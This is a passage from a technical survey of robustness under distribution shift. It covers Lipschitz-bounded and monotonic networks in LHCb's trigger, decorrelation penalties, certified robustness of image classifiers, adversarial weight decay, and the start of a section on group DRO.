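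Recalibration looks like a better remedy than penalising coefficients for most of the drift described here, because so much of it affected the average prediction. It is also easier in hospitals than relabelling is for malware detectors, because a hospital's records normally show within a month whether a patient died within 30 days. However, these results include no direct comparison between a penalised model left alone and an unpenalised one that developers recalibrated.

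Recalibration cannot correct the relative weights of the predictors, so developers have to refit the model if these have changed a lot. It can also mislead if doctors act on the predictions. When preventive treatment works, fewer high-risk patients have complications, so the model appears to overpredict, and recalibration lowers the predicted risk of the patients who need the treatment. Recalibration also has to wait until the new hospital has recorded outcomes, whereas a penalty is applied when the model is first fitted.

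## Particle selection at CERN's LHCb experiment

The Large Hadron Collider (LHC) at CERN, the European physics laboratory near Geneva, makes bunches of protons cross inside four large detectors. In one of them, LHCb, about 30 million crossings a second produce at least one visible collision, which is far more data than can be stored. Software called the trigger therefore selects which data to keep in real time. It works in two stages and reduces the data from 4 terabytes to 10 gigabytes a second, according to Delaney, Schulte and colleagues (2023), in *Applications of Lipschitz neural networks to the Run 3 LHCb trigger system*. Physicists can't recover the discarded data, so they can't apply a better trigger to those collisions later.

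The classifiers in the trigger learn from simulated collisions, because nobody can look up which particles a real collision produced. Their training data therefore always differ from the data they process in use. The SMARTHEP Network's *Review of Machine Learning for Real-Time Analysis at the Large Hadron Collider* (2025) warns that a network may learn relationships that exist only in the simulation, and that the trigger may then reject entire classes of collisions. Better simulations only partly solve this problem, because physicists run the experiment to discover what the simulations leave out. The detector also changes over time, for example when one of its parts moves by a few millimetres.

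### Bounding the network layer by layer

Kitouni, Nolte and Williams (2021), in *Robust and Provably Monotonic Networks*, developed a network for LHCb whose Lipschitz constant stays below a limit K that the developer chooses in advance. If g is the network's score, then for any two inputs x and x′

|g(x) − g(x′)| ≤ K·(|x₁ − x₁′| + |x₂ − x₂′| + …)

The distance between two inputs is the sum of the absolute changes in their values. With this distance, the sensitivity of a linear score is its largest absolute weight. For a network, the bound limits the change in score to at most K per unit of change in any single input.

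The method enforces this bound through the layers. For each input of a layer, add up the absolute values of the weights that connect it to the layer's outputs. The largest of these totals is the norm of the layer, and the layer can stretch a distance by at most this factor. The product of the layer norms therefore limits how far the whole network can stretch a distance. With m layers, each may have a norm of at most K^(1/m). At every training step, the method rescales the weights that leave each input:

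w ← w / max(1, total/K^(1/m))

The method leaves weights unchanged if their total is within the limit. An older method divides the entire layer by its norm, so large weights on one input also shrink the weights on all the others. Kitouni and colleagues found that networks tended to train better when each input had its own limit. Each layer also has a fixed limit, which avoids the problem weight decay has when scale moves between layers.

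ReLU, a function used between layers, sets negative values to zero, which makes many bounded networks less sensitive than the limit allows. Anil, Lucas and Grosse (2018), in *Sorting Out Lipschitz Function Approximation*, proposed GroupSort, which instead divides a layer's values into groups and sorts each group in ascending order. Sorting changes only the order of the values, so it loses no information about their size.

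The absolute value |x| shows how ReLU and GroupSort differ. With K = 1, the first layer can compute x/2 and −x/2, because the absolute values of the two weights applied to x add up to 1. ReLU turns these values into |x|/2 and 0, so a second layer with a norm of 1 can produce at most |x|/2. GroupSort turns them into −|x|/2 and |x|/2, so a second layer with weights of −1 and 1 produces exactly |x|.

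A network with two inputs shows the whole procedure. Let K = 4, so that each of the two layers may have a norm of at most 2. Suppose that training has produced a first layer that computes 3x₁ + x₂ and −x₁ + x₂. The absolute weights leaving x₁ add up to 4, so the method halves them. Those leaving x₂ add up to 2 and don't change. The first layer now computes

h₁ = 1.5x₁ + x₂

h₂ = −0.5x₁ + x₂

GroupSort puts the smaller value first. Suppose the second layer gives the smaller value a weight of 1 and the larger one a weight of −3. The method reduces the −3 to −2, so the score is

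g = min(h₁, h₂) − 2·max(h₁, h₂)

When x₁ is positive, h₁ is the larger value and g = −3.5x₁ − x₂, whereas without the limits g would have been −10x₁ − 2x₂. When x₁ is negative, g = 2.5x₁ − x₂. With the limits, all the slopes lie between −4 and 4, as the bound requires. A measurement error of 0.1 in x₁ can therefore change the score by at most 0.4, and the change is 0.35 when x₁ is positive.

The bound also limits the influence of faulty training examples. In a small test, Kitouni and colleagues trained networks on points from a sine curve, one of which had a large error. The curves fitted by the unbounded networks bent towards this point. Those fitted by the bounded networks, with K = 1, were effectively unaffected, because reaching the point would have required a slope steeper than the limit.

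### Making the score rise with chosen inputs

LHCb's main selection algorithms look for particles that contain a beauty or charm quark. Such particles typically fly about a centimetre before they decay into others. The classifier's inputs include the decay products' momentum at right angles to the beam and how far their paths miss the original collision point.

Kitouni and colleagues found that an unbounded network rejected candidates with very large displacements. This was correct for the training data, in which extreme displacements are more common among background candidates, for instance when a particle hits detector material and creates new ones. But physicists particularly want to study the longest-lived particles, and undiscovered particles might also travel unusually far, and no simulation can include all of these possibilities.

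Their solution is to add a linear term to the bounded score:

f(x) = g(x) + K·(sum of the chosen inputs)

The slope of g in any input is at least −K, so the slope of f in a chosen input can't be negative. This makes f monotonic in that input, meaning that f never falls as the input rises. In the example above, adding 4x₁ + 4x₂ gives 0.5x₁ + 3x₂ for positive x₁ and 6.5x₁ + 3x₂ for negative x₁. The original score fell as x₁ rose above zero, but the new one rises with x₁ everywhere.

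This guarantee weakens the bound on sensitivity. The slope of f in a chosen input can range from 0 to 2K, so an error of 0.1 in x₁ could now change the score by up to 0.8 instead of 0.4.

The distance measure also matters. For f to be flat in two chosen inputs at once, g must have a slope of −K in both. With L2 distances, the sensitivity of g would then be √2·K, above the limit. *Expressive Monotonic Neural Networks* (Nolte, Kitouni and Williams, 2023) shows that measuring distance by the sum of absolute changes avoids this conflict, because it limits each slope separately.

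The monotonic guarantee holds even for inputs unlike any in the training data, so it protects against some shifts better than a bound on sensitivity alone. Kitouni and colleagues trained monotonic and unconstrained networks on noisy points from a logarithmic curve, leaving out part of the range. In the missing part, the unconstrained networks' outputs were erratic and sometimes decreased where the true curve rises, while the monotonic networks' outputs never decreased.

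However, the guarantee holds only if all other inputs stay the same. A longer-lived particle changes several inputs at once, and some of those changes may lower its score. Delaney and colleagues saw this effect in simulated decays of a type absent from the training data. A bounded monotonic network kept more of the highly displaced candidates than an unconstrained network of the same size and did about as well on the rest. It still kept a smaller share of the wanted candidates at the largest displacements, because only some of its inputs were monotonic.

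### The cost of the monotonic term

Kitouni and colleagues report that the monotonic models kept a nearly constant share of particles with lifetimes above a few picoseconds (trillionths of a second), but lost a few percent of overall efficiency. One of these models, a set of boosted decision trees, has no Lipschitz bound and showed the same trade-off, so the loss probably comes from the monotonic requirement.

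The monotonic network keeps fewer common decays and more of the rare decays of long-lived particles. Whether this counts as a loss depends on how one values the particles. Overall efficiency gives every decay the same weight, so a classifier can miss the rare ones with little effect on the total. The trade-off is similar to accepting lower average accuracy to improve worst-group accuracy.

Kitouni and colleagues also compared their network with an unconstrained one on 24 kinds of beauty decay and 17 kinds of charm decay. They describe their network's loss of efficiency as small and argue that the true loss is probably negligible, because the comparison assumes the simulation is perfect. An unconstrained network would probably lose some of its advantage on real collisions, but they did not measure this. The unconstrained network lacked both the bound and the monotonic term, so the comparison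 can't separate their effects on efficiency.

Nolte and colleagues also tested their method on public data sets, where their networks did about as well as or better than earlier monotonic methods while using far fewer parameters. In predicting whether offenders would reoffend, for instance, their network reached 69.3 percent accuracy with 37 parameters, compared with 68.8 percent for a method with 23,112. Because both methods are monotonic, this result does not show how accurate an unconstrained model would have been.

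### Choosing K from the detector's resolution

In most applications, nobody knows how large a shift to expect in each input, but physicists know roughly how precisely a detector measures each quantity. In *Development of the Topological Trigger for LHCb Run 3*, Schulte, Delaney and colleagues (2023) tried a range of values for K, seeking high efficiency on simulated signals and a score that would change little when the inputs varied within the detector's resolution. They chose 1.75 for two-particle candidates and 2.0 for three-particle candidates.

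Many of the inputs are natural logarithms, so a 10 percent error in the underlying quantity changes the input by about 0.095. With K = 1.75, this can change the score by at most 0.17, or by 0.33 for inputs with an added linear term. Developers can rescale an input to give it a stricter or looser limit than the others.

A small K, like small weights, guarantees little by itself, because LHCb sets the trigger's threshold to fit its storage and could adjust that threshold to offset any rescaling of the scores. K affects decisions only through training, so its effect depends on the loss, as with bounded image classifiers.

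### Lepton identification with and without the bound

The cleanest test of the bound comes from a different part of the trigger, which identifies electrons and muons. Both are leptons, and a muon is essentially a heavier electron. In *Real-time lepton identification at LHCb in Run 3 using Lipschitz neural networks* (September 2026), Casais Vidal, Richardson and colleagues compared the networks LHCb had deployed with otherwise identical ones whose limits were too high to have any practical effect. These networks have no monotonic term, so the comparison isolates the bound's effect.

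The muon network has five layers of width 10, and its five inputs describe how well a particle's path lines up with signals in four muon stations behind iron absorbers. Most other particles stop before reaching these stations. The electron network has four layers of width 12, and its six inputs describe the energy a particle deposits in a calorimeter and the shape of the resulting particle shower. Each network has only about 500 parameters because the trigger has about 13 microseconds for each event.

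The networks use a slightly different normalisation, which limits each weight in the first layer and, in later layers, the sum of the absolute weights entering each node. The product of these limits is again a bound on the sensitivity. Anil and colleagues proved that GroupSort networks of this form can approximate any function that satisfies the bound. The bound therefore reduces accuracy only if the best classifier's score is steeper than the bound allows or if training fails to find a good classifier within it.

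Casais Vidal and colleagues chose the smallest K that kept the best performance on validation data. The two versions performed identically under nominal conditions, as expected from this rule.

They then distorted the simulated detector and recalculated the inputs. For muons, they moved one station sideways and its neighbour the same distance in the opposite direction. They measured efficiency at a threshold where 10 percent of pions, a common background particle, passed as muons. For electrons, they made the showers wider and used a threshold that let 2.5 percent of background particles pass.

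Small distortions barely affected either version, but with the muon stations displaced by 20 millimetres, the bounded network had an efficiency of 83 percent and the unbounded one 75 percent. With electron showers 30 percent wider, the figures were 81 and 76 percent. The comparison holds the share of misidentified background particles fixed, so rescaling the scores could not have produced these differences. They are good evidence that the bound usefully changed what the networks learned.

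The muon stress test puts two neighbouring stations 40 millimetres out of line with each other and leaves the error uncorrected, which goes far beyond what physicists expect in practice. After maintenance, they determine the stations' positions first with an optical survey accurate to a few millimetres and then with the paths of known muons, as *Performance of the LHCb muon detector in Run 3* (Albicocco, Anelli and colleagues, 2026) describes. In early 2024 they found horizontal displacements of up to about 10 millimetres and entered the measured positions in a database, which corrected the inputs for later collisions.

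For smaller displacements, using a network seems to matter more than limiting its weights. The earlier muon method relied on a single measure of how well the path matched the signals. Its efficiency fell from 75 to 49 percent at a displacement of 10 millimetres, while small distortions hardly affected either network. Both networks use that measure and four others, which is probably why they were much less sensitive to the displacement.

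Simple rules can, however, be more robust than networks. *Uncovering Hidden Systematics in Neural Network Models for High Energy Physics* (2026) tested three kinds of physics network on inputs altered within the known uncertainties. The networks' performance fell by several percent or less, even though the distribution of each input and the linear correlations between inputs looked unchanged. Simple thresholds on the inputs were hardly affected. The results probably differ from LHCb's because the distortions were different. A threshold on one input depends only on that input's distribution, which the alterations preserved, whereas moving the muon stations directly changes the measure that the old method used. Training on a mixture of normal and altered examples greatly reduced the networks' drop in performance, so a Lipschitz bound is not the only remedy.

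All the results for the lepton networks come from simulation, and the distortions were simulated too. Casais Vidal and colleagues report that the networks have run stably in the real trigger, but they do not compare bounded and unbounded versions on real collisions. The muon network was deliberately trained with mainly protons as background, although most of the background in real data consists of pions. Some pions turn into muons in flight, which can complicate training. The network also rejected pions well, but without a corresponding result for the unbounded version, we can't attribute this to the bound.

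Casais Vidal and colleagues say that a tighter bound would protect better against large distortions but reduce performance under nominal conditions, though they give no figures for this trade-off. They decided against a tighter bound for the current detector. It may become worthwhile after the LHC's upgrade, when they expect the detector's response to degrade significantly during data taking. The LHC shut down for this upgrade in June 2026 and should restart in 2030 (Conover 2026, *CERN shutters the Large Hadron Collider for a major transformation*).

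### More collisions per crossing

LHCb's upgrade before 2022 caused a shift in the data that neither the bound nor the monotonic term could handle. The average number of visible collisions per crossing rose from 1.1 to 5.3. *Decorrelation of neural networks from particle lifetimes* (Albrecht, Bertolin and colleagues, July 2026) describes the effect on the trigger that selects beauty particles. When several collisions happen at once, the software sometimes combines two particles from one collision with a third from another. Their paths then appear to meet far from the collision point, as if a long-lived particle had decayed there.

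Real beauty particles and ordinary random combinations both become exponentially rarer at longer lifetimes, so most long-lived candidates come from these mixed-up collisions. A long apparent lifetime is now weaker evidence of a beauty particle than it used to be, which is a form of concept shift. A network trained on simulations of the new conditions learns to give long-lived candidates lower scores. These scores may be accurate on average, but they make the trigger discard too many long-lived particles, which biases measurements of how particles decay over time.

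The Lipschitz bound doesn't prevent this, since it limits how quickly the score may change but not whether it falls. The monotonic term should help, but the network receives only quantities related to the particle's true lifetime, not the lifetime itself. Its score has to rise with just some of these quantities, so the others can still lower the score of a long-lived candidate.

Albrecht and colleagues instead added a decorrelation penalty to the training loss, which grows with the dependence between the score and the lifetime:

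loss + λ·(dependence of the score on lifetime)

As with a weight penalty, λ sets the strength. They compared two ways of measuring the dependence. The first, DisCo, comes from *DisCo Fever* (Kasieczka and Shih, 2020) and uses distance correlation, which measures whether pairs of candidates with very different lifetimes also tend to have very different scores. Unlike ordinary correlation, it also detects relationships that don't follow a straight line.

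The second, MoDe, comes from *Enhancing searches for resonances with machine learning and moment decomposition* (Kitouni, Nachman and colleagues, 2020). It divides the candidates into lifetime ranges and calculates the share in each range that scores below a given value. It then fits a simple curve to the change in this share with lifetime and penalises deviations from the curve. Albrecht and colleagues allowed a quadratic curve that could only rise or only fall, so the network could still reject candidates with very short lifetimes, most of which are background, without a large penalty.

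They tested the networks on simulated decays of a neutral beauty particle and set the thresholds so that each version produced the same amount of data. They then fitted a straight line to the efficiency at lifetimes above 4 picoseconds. The table gives their slopes, converted to percentage points per picosecond, and the fitted efficiencies at 5 and 10 picoseconds.

| Candidates | Penalty | Slope (points per picosecond) | Efficiency at 5 ps | Efficiency at 10 ps |
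|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two particles | None | −2.5 ± 0.4 | 58.6% | 46.1% |
| Two particles | DisCo | −1.3 ± 0.5 | 56.5% | 50.0% |
| Two particles | MoDe | −1.1 ± 0.2 | 59.9% | 54.3% |
| Three particles | None | −2.2 ± 0.3 | 62.5% | 51.4% |
| Three particles | DisCo | −0.9 ± 0.1 | 60.9% | 56.5% |
| Three particles | MoDe | −0.7 ± 0.6 | 63.8% | 60.5% |

Both penalties reduced the steepness of the decline by about half or more. Albrecht and colleagues prefer MoDe and note that its slope for three particles is almost consistent with zero. That is partly because the slope is so uncertain, and the slopes alone do not show a clear difference between the two penalties. MoDe's efficiency at intermediate lifetimes is a better argument for it. On the fitted lines, MoDe keeps as many particles as the network without a penalty by about 4 picoseconds, while DisCo keeps fewer until about 6 or 7.

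The penalties can also reduce classification performance. Albrecht and colleagues looked for the strongest decorrelation that did not reduce it significantly, and chose λ = 0.8 for DisCo and λ = 0.2 for MoDe. The AUC fell only slightly at these values, but stronger MoDe penalties lowered the AUC, precision and recall. A decorrelation penalty protects only the quantity that developers name in advance. They could name lifetime here because they had identified the background and knew which measurements it would distort.

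## Image classifiers with guaranteed bounds on sensitivity

The LHCb networks have only a few inputs, and physicists know roughly how far off each one can be. An ordinary image classifier has thousands of inputs, and an attacker can alter its answer with changes too small to see. Researchers who bound the sensitivity of image classifiers mostly want to rule out such attacks. For a given image, they can prove that no change below a certain size will alter the classifier's answer. There is much less evidence on whether the same bound helps when the camera or the weather changes.

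### From a margin to a certified radius

The earlier guarantee for linear classifiers extends to any two-class score f(x), with an upper limit K on the Lipschitz constant in place of the dual norm of the weights. If d is a change to the image and ‖d‖ is its L2 norm, then for an image with a positive score,

f(x + d) ≥ f(x) − K‖d‖

and the right side stays above zero as long as ‖d‖ is less than f(x)/K. The same argument works for negative scores, so no change shorter than

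certified radius = |f(x)|/K

can alter the decision. An image with a score of 0.6 under a bound of K = 2 has a certified radius of 0.3. The true distance to the decision boundary may be larger, because the score may change more slowly than the bound allows.

With more than two classes, the network computes one score for each class, and K limits the L2 change in the whole list of scores per unit of change in the input. The worst change lowers the highest score and raises the second highest by the same amount. A worst-case change of size s shrinks the gap between these two scores by √2·s, so the certified radius is the gap divided by √2·K.

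*Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) compares an ordinary network with a bounded one on the same photograph. The ordinary network's highest score exceeded the next by 10.2, but a change of length 0.07 erased that lead. The bounded network, with K = 1, had a lead of only 0.34, yet its certified radius was about 0.24, meaning that no smaller change could alter its answer. A large lead is therefore weak evidence of robustness unless the Lipschitz constant is known.

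A certificate guarantees that a decision is stable, but the decision can still be wrong. Researchers therefore report certified accuracy, the share of test images that a network classifies correctly with a certified radius of at least a stated size. Clean accuracy is the accuracy on unaltered test images, which here is the same as in-distribution accuracy.

Early methods controlled each layer's spectral norm, the largest factor by which its weight matrix can stretch an input. Parseval networks (2017) added a penalty that pushes each matrix towards being orthogonal, which would make it preserve all lengths, but the penalty competes with the training loss, so the matrices may not become orthogonal. Spectral normalisation (2018) divides each matrix by an estimate of its spectral norm. The usual estimate rises towards the true value, so stopping the calculation early leaves the estimate too low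 and the certified radius too large. Brau and colleagues give an example of such an error, in which a flawed program certified 98.42 percent of a set of handwritten digits, although attacks within the certified distance succeeded more often than that figure allows.

### The best certified accuracy so far

Most tests use CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories, and a radius of 36/255. Each photograph has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each, or 3,072 numbers, and each number usually takes one of 256 levels. A radius of 36/255 allows one number to change by 36 levels if the rest stay the same, or all of them to change by 36/√3072, about 0.65 of a level.

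*Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2025) introduced a network called BRONet, which builds orthogonal layers from smaller, unconstrained matrices. *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) instead designed the training updates to keep the matrices orthogonal. This reduced the computation needed for training enough to make networks with up to two billion weights practical. The table gives the results that Hu and colleagues report for both networks.

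| Data set | Network | Extra AI-generated training images | Radius | Clean accuracy (%) | Certified accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | BRONet | No | 36/255 | 81.6 | 70.6 |
| CIFAR-10 | LipNeXt | No | 36/255 | 85.0 | 73.2 |
| CIFAR-10 | BRONet | Yes | 36/255 | 87.2 | 78.3 |
| CIFAR-10 | LipNeXt | Yes | 36/255 | 92.7 | 81.7 |
| ImageNet | BRONet | Yes | 36/255 | 52.3 | 40.7 |
| ImageNet | LipNeXt | No | 36/255 | 57.0 | 41.2 |
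| ImageNet | LipNeXt | No | 1 | 41.0 | 22.4 |

The last two rows are separately trained networks. Aiming for the larger radius cost 16 points of clean accuracy.

Hu and colleagues do not report results for the same network without the bound, so the accuracy cost as defined earlier is unknown. Rough comparisons suggest it is substantial. Ordinary networks passed 95 percent on CIFAR-10 about a decade ago. On ImageNet, Inception v3 reached 67.18 percent in 2016 with weight decay alone, ten points more than the best LipNeXt result. These networks differ from LipNeXt in much more than the bound, so the differences could overstate or understate the accuracy cost.

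### Do bounded networks lack capacity?

Lai and colleagues attribute the gap to limited capacity, arguing that bounded networks can represent too few functions to achieve large margins on all their training examples. Their training loss therefore stops rewarding increases in an example's margin once it is large enough, so that the network can improve the margins of other examples.

Béthune, Boissin and colleagues (2021), in *Pay attention to your loss*, reply with the rescaling argument from earlier. Dividing an ordinary network's scores by its Lipschitz constant gives a network with a constant of 1 and the same decisions, so the bound doesn't rule out any decision boundary. To demonstrate this, they assigned random labels to the images in CIFAR-100, a similar collection with 100 categories, and trained a bounded network to reproduce the labels. It got 99.96 percent right, which it could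 do only by memorising them.

Both positions can be correct, because one concerns a classifier's decisions and the other concerns its margins. Rescaling preserves the decisions but shrinks the margins, so the certified radii do not improve. If two images from different classes are 0.2 apart, no classifier that labels both correctly can give both a certified radius above 0.1. A bounded network can therefore separate classes that lie close together, but not with large margins.

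In the random-label experiment, certified accuracy also depended strongly on the loss. Béthune and colleagues trained the same architecture with two losses, and both versions reproduced at least 99.8 percent of the labels. Certified accuracy on the training images at 36/255 was 38 percent with cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers, and 91 percent with a loss that combined the hinge loss with a reward for larger margins. Accuracy on new images was 1 percent in both cases, as expected with random labels, so a network can have large certified radii on its training data without learning anything useful.

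Network size matters for harder data. When Hu and colleagues made a 32-layer network four times as wide, its clean accuracy on 400 of ImageNet's categories rose from 40.5 to 51.7 percent, and its certified accuracy at a radius of 1 from 22.9 to 30.0 percent.

Bounded networks also lack some standard components. According to Kitouni and colleagues, they cannot directly use batch normalisation, which makes ordinary networks easier to train by rescaling a layer's values according to how much they vary. If the values vary very little, the rescaling can break the bound. Attention, the central operation of transformer networks, has no finite Lipschitz constant, and Brau and colleagues know of no transformer certified at radii comparable to those of convolutional networks. The lack of these components may therefore explain part of the gap.

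### Training loss and temperature

For two classes, cross-entropy is the logistic loss from earlier with an added factor τ, called the temperature:

loss = log(1 + e^(−τm))

where m is the margin. An ordinary network can increase its weights until the loss is almost zero, so the choice of τ matters little. A bounded network cannot, and τ determines which examples it concentrates on.

The loss has a gradient e^(0.1τ) times as large for an image that the network gets wrong by 0.1 as for one that it gets right by 0.1. At τ = 1, the usual default, this factor is only 1.1, so training enlarges margins that are already positive almost as strongly as it corrects errors. The factor is about 5 at τ = 16 and about 600 at τ = 64. With a very small τ, training maximises the average margin. Béthune and colleagues prove that the resulting classifier can be wrong almost half the time, even if the classes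 do not overlap.

Kitouni and colleagues demonstrate the problem on two moons, a standard toy data set of two interlocking crescents of points. The crescents do not overlap, so a bounded network can separate them perfectly. But it cannot output the labels 1 and −1, because points from different crescents are too close together. If two such points are 0.4 apart and K is 1, their scores can differ by at most 0.4. Scores of 0.2 and −0.2 would classify both correctly, but their squared error would still be high because they are far from 1 and −1.

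In this example, squared error and cross-entropy at the default temperature did not produce a perfectly accurate classifier. Raising the temperature τ fixes this for cross-entropy, and Kitouni and colleagues used τ = 16. They also tried a hinge loss whose target margin for each point was half the distance to the nearest point of the other class. This loss gave the largest margins of any accurate classifier they trained, but they expect it to work less well for data with many inputs, where the training points are sparse.

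Béthune and colleagues measured the effect of τ on CIFAR-10 with a small bounded network. The table gives percentages of test images. Worst-case accuracy is at least the certified accuracy and at most the accuracy under an actual attack, which the last column shows.

| τ | Clean accuracy | Certified at 36/255 | Certified at 108/255 | Under attack at 108/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 62.8 | 30.8 | 2.0 | 38.8 |
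| 4 | 62.1 | 42.9 | 13.1 | 44.3 |
| 2 | 56.8 | 44.6 | 23.1 | 45.7 |
| 1 | 51.0 | 43.3 | 29.3 | 40.4 |
| 0.5 | 45.0 | 39.8 | 30.4 | 36.9 |
| 0.25 | 40.6 | 37.0 | 29.7 | 35.1 |

Lowering τ from 8 to 4 reduces clean accuracy by less than one point and raises certified accuracy at the smaller radius by 12 points. Lowering it from 4 to 1 reduces clean accuracy by another 11 points and adds almost nothing to certified accuracy at the smaller radius, though it more than doubles it at the larger one. Anyone who cared only about the smaller radius and left τ at its default of 1 would lose those 11 points for almost no gain, and might attribute the loss to the bound rather than to τ.

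These accuracies are low partly because Béthune and colleagues used no data augmentation, such as flipped or cropped copies of the training images. In another experiment with augmentation, an even smaller bounded network reached 88.2 percent after they had tuned the loss. But clean and certified accuracy traded off there too, so this does not mean that certificates are free. (Brau and colleagues divide the scores by the temperature instead of multiplying them, so in their account a higher temperature lowers clean accuracy.)

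### The amount of training data

Prach and Lampert (2024), in *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification*, argue that the main obstacle is a lack of data. They found that bounded networks can fit their training images with large margins and can classify new images well when robustness isn't required, but struggle to classify new images with large margins.

In one theoretical example, many features are randomly 1 or −1, and the label is an arbitrary function of them. One more feature equals the label times a tiny number δ. A classifier that uses only this last feature is always right on unchanged data, but a change of length δ can make the feature useless. A robust classifier has to learn the arbitrary function instead, which it can do only by seeing the combinations of features with their labels. For 50,000 training examples, as in CIFAR-10, the example uses 22 random features, which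 have about 4.2 million combinations. The training data cover at most 1.2 percent of these, and a robust classifier can only guess the labels of the rest.

Real photographs resemble this example, though they are less extreme. Prach and Lampert found directions in the CIFAR-10 data that contain a tiny share of the variation but are enough for accurate classification. A bounded network cannot rely on them. The limit favours features that vary a lot, whether or not they are reliable, as in the earlier example of a spurious feature on a larger scale.

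Results with extra data support this explanation. When Hu and colleagues added AI-generated images to the CIFAR-10 training set, the same network's clean accuracy rose from 85.0 to 88.2 percent, and its certified accuracy at 36/255 rose from 73.2 to 79.2 percent. According to Brau and colleagues, Prach and Lampert measured a gain of about 5 percent in certified accuracy each time the training set doubled. The amount of data needed for such gains grows quickly, since four doublings require sixteen times as much.

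### Weight decay under attack

A weight penalty gives no certificate, but it can make attacks less successful. In *Improving Robustness with Adaptive Weight Decay*, Ghiasi, Shafahi and Ardekani (2022) studied one such penalty, weight decay, in adversarially trained networks. These networks often overfit, resisting attacks on their training images much better than attacks on new ones. Stronger weight decay reduces this overfitting but also prevents the network from fitting the training images well.

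Their method recalculates the strength of the decay at every step:

λ = c·‖gradient of the loss‖/‖w‖

The size of the weight decay term, λ‖w‖, is then always the same fraction c of the size of the loss gradient. For CIFAR-10, the best c was 0.022. The attacks in the table could change every colour value by up to 8 levels.

| Data set | Weight decay | Weight norm | Clean accuracy (%) | Accuracy under attack (%) |
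|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Constant | 35.58 | 84.31 | 45.19 |
| CIFAR-10 | Adaptive | 7.11 | 87.08 | 50.03 |
| CIFAR-100 | Constant | 51.32 | 60.15 | 22.53 |
| CIFAR-100 | Adaptive | 13.41 | 61.39 | 27.15 |

Ghiasi and colleagues tuned both versions and tried up to twice as many values for constant decay, so the comparison is fair in one important respect. Accuracy under attack rose on all six of their data sets, and clean accuracy rose on five.

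It is less certain whether the smaller weights caused the improvement. On the CIFAR-10 training data, the network with adaptive decay scored 0.08 on the objective that constant decay is meant to minimise, while the network with constant decay scored 0.58. Training with constant decay therefore did not reach the minimum, and some of the gain may come from better optimisation. Both versions also limit the weights, so the experiment does not measure the effect of decay compared with no decay.

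In *Adversarial Rademacher Complexity of Deep Neural Networks*, Xiao, Fan and colleagues (2026) provide some theoretical support for keeping weights small. They prove a limit on how much worse a network under attack can do on new images than on its training images. The limit grows with the product of the layers' weight norms and shrinks with the square root of the number of training images. In their experiments, networks with larger norms also had a larger gap between performance under attack on training images and on new ones.

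Adversarial training can require larger weights than ordinary training. Suppose that a linear classifier has one feature and two training examples, a negative one at 0 and a positive one at 1. Margins of 1 on both require a weight of 2. To keep these margins when an attacker can move each example by 0.4, the classifier needs a score of −1 at 0.4 and 1 at 0.6, which requires a weight of 10. The decision boundary is at 0.5 in both cases, so the larger weight does not change the classifier's robustness.

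### Blur, noise, weather and new cameras

Everyday changes to a photograph are far larger than the certified radii. Brightening a CIFAR-10 image by 10 levels moves it by 10 × √3072/255, or about 2.2, which is 15 times the usual radius. Shifting the image by a few pixels changes nearly every pixel value. A certificate for a clean photograph therefore doesn't cover images like those from the camera traps in the first section. A bounded network can also certify its prediction for the blurred image itself, but that prediction may be wrong.

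The bound could still help without a guarantee, and should help more with some changes than others. Random noise with a standard deviation of 10 levels moves an image about as far as brightening it by 10 levels. But for a linear score with K = 1, the noise mostly cancels and typically changes the score by only 0.04, while brightening moves every number in the same direction and can change the score by up to 2.2. An image with a score of 0.2 would almost certainly keep its classification after the noise but might not after the brightening. Deep networks are not linear over such distances, so this is only a rough guide.

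The standard tests come from *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (2019), which introduced altered versions of ImageNet and CIFAR-10 called ImageNet-C and CIFAR-10-C. The alterations include noise, blur, simulated weather and digital effects such as changes in contrast. Networks are not supposed to train on these alterations.

Few studies have measured how accurately networks with guaranteed bounds classify altered images. In *A Scalable Approach for Safe and Robust Learning via Lipschitz-Constrained Networks* (2025), a network with a limited Lipschitz constant classified handwritten digits with added random noise more accurately than the other networks compared, at every noise level. The bound should help most against this type of change, and the task is very easy. The main results for LipNeXt, the strongest certified network, cover only clean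 and certified accuracy.

*CTBENCH* (2024) tested a broader set of changes, using certified training instead. This method minimises an upper limit on a network's loss within a small region around each training image, without fixing a Lipschitz constant. On handwritten digits altered in 15 ways, none of them used in training, it improved accuracy over standard training for every alteration except brightness. Adversarial training did not improve accuracy for brightness either, which fits the calculation for a linear score. The results on CIFAR-10-C were similar.

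Adversarial training, which offers no guarantee, also helps with altered photographs. *On the effectiveness of adversarial training against common corruptions* (2021) found it to be a strong baseline on CIFAR-10-C and on a 100-category version of ImageNet-C, with a larger gain on CIFAR-10-C. But protection against small changes does not cover every type of alteration in these datasets. *Learning perturbation sets for robust machine learning* (2020) left out noise because it resembles the small changes researchers already study, and trained a separate model to imitate blur, weather and digital changes.

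None of these tests uses photographs from a new camera. For a comparison like the one for LHCb's lepton networks, researchers would train the same image network at several values of K, tune the temperature for each, and test each version on photographs from a camera that supplied no training data.

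## Rare groups and rare classes

Some shifts change how common each kind of example is without changing the examples themselves. For instance, a classifier trained on few photographs of blond men may do badly on data that contains many. Worst-group accuracy measures exposure to this kind of shift, because average accuracy cannot fall below it if only the mix of the predefined groups changes.

Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, studied the problem with three data sets that have since become standard. For one of them, Waterbirds, they cut birds out of photographs and pasted them onto new backgrounds. The task is to tell waterbirds from landbirds. The background is a spurious feature, because 95 percent of the waterbirds in the training data are on water and 95 percent of the landbirds are on land. The smallest of the four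 groups defined by bird and background is waterbirds on land, with 56 of the 4,795 training images.

CelebA is a collection of celebrity photographs, and the task is to tell blond hair from dark hair. The spurious feature is gender, because only 1,387 of the 162,770 training images show blond men. MultiNLI consists of pairs of sentences, and the model has to decide whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. The people who wrote the contradictions often used words such as "never" and "nobody", so these words predict a contradiction. In the smallest group, with 1,521 of 206,175 pairs, the second sentence contains such a word but follows from the first.

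### Training for the worst group

Ordinary training minimises the average loss over all examples, so a group counts in proportion to its size. Group DRO (short for distributionally robust optimisation) minimises the loss of whichever group is doing worst:

ordinary training: minimise Σ (n_g/n)·L_g

group DRO: minimise max L_g

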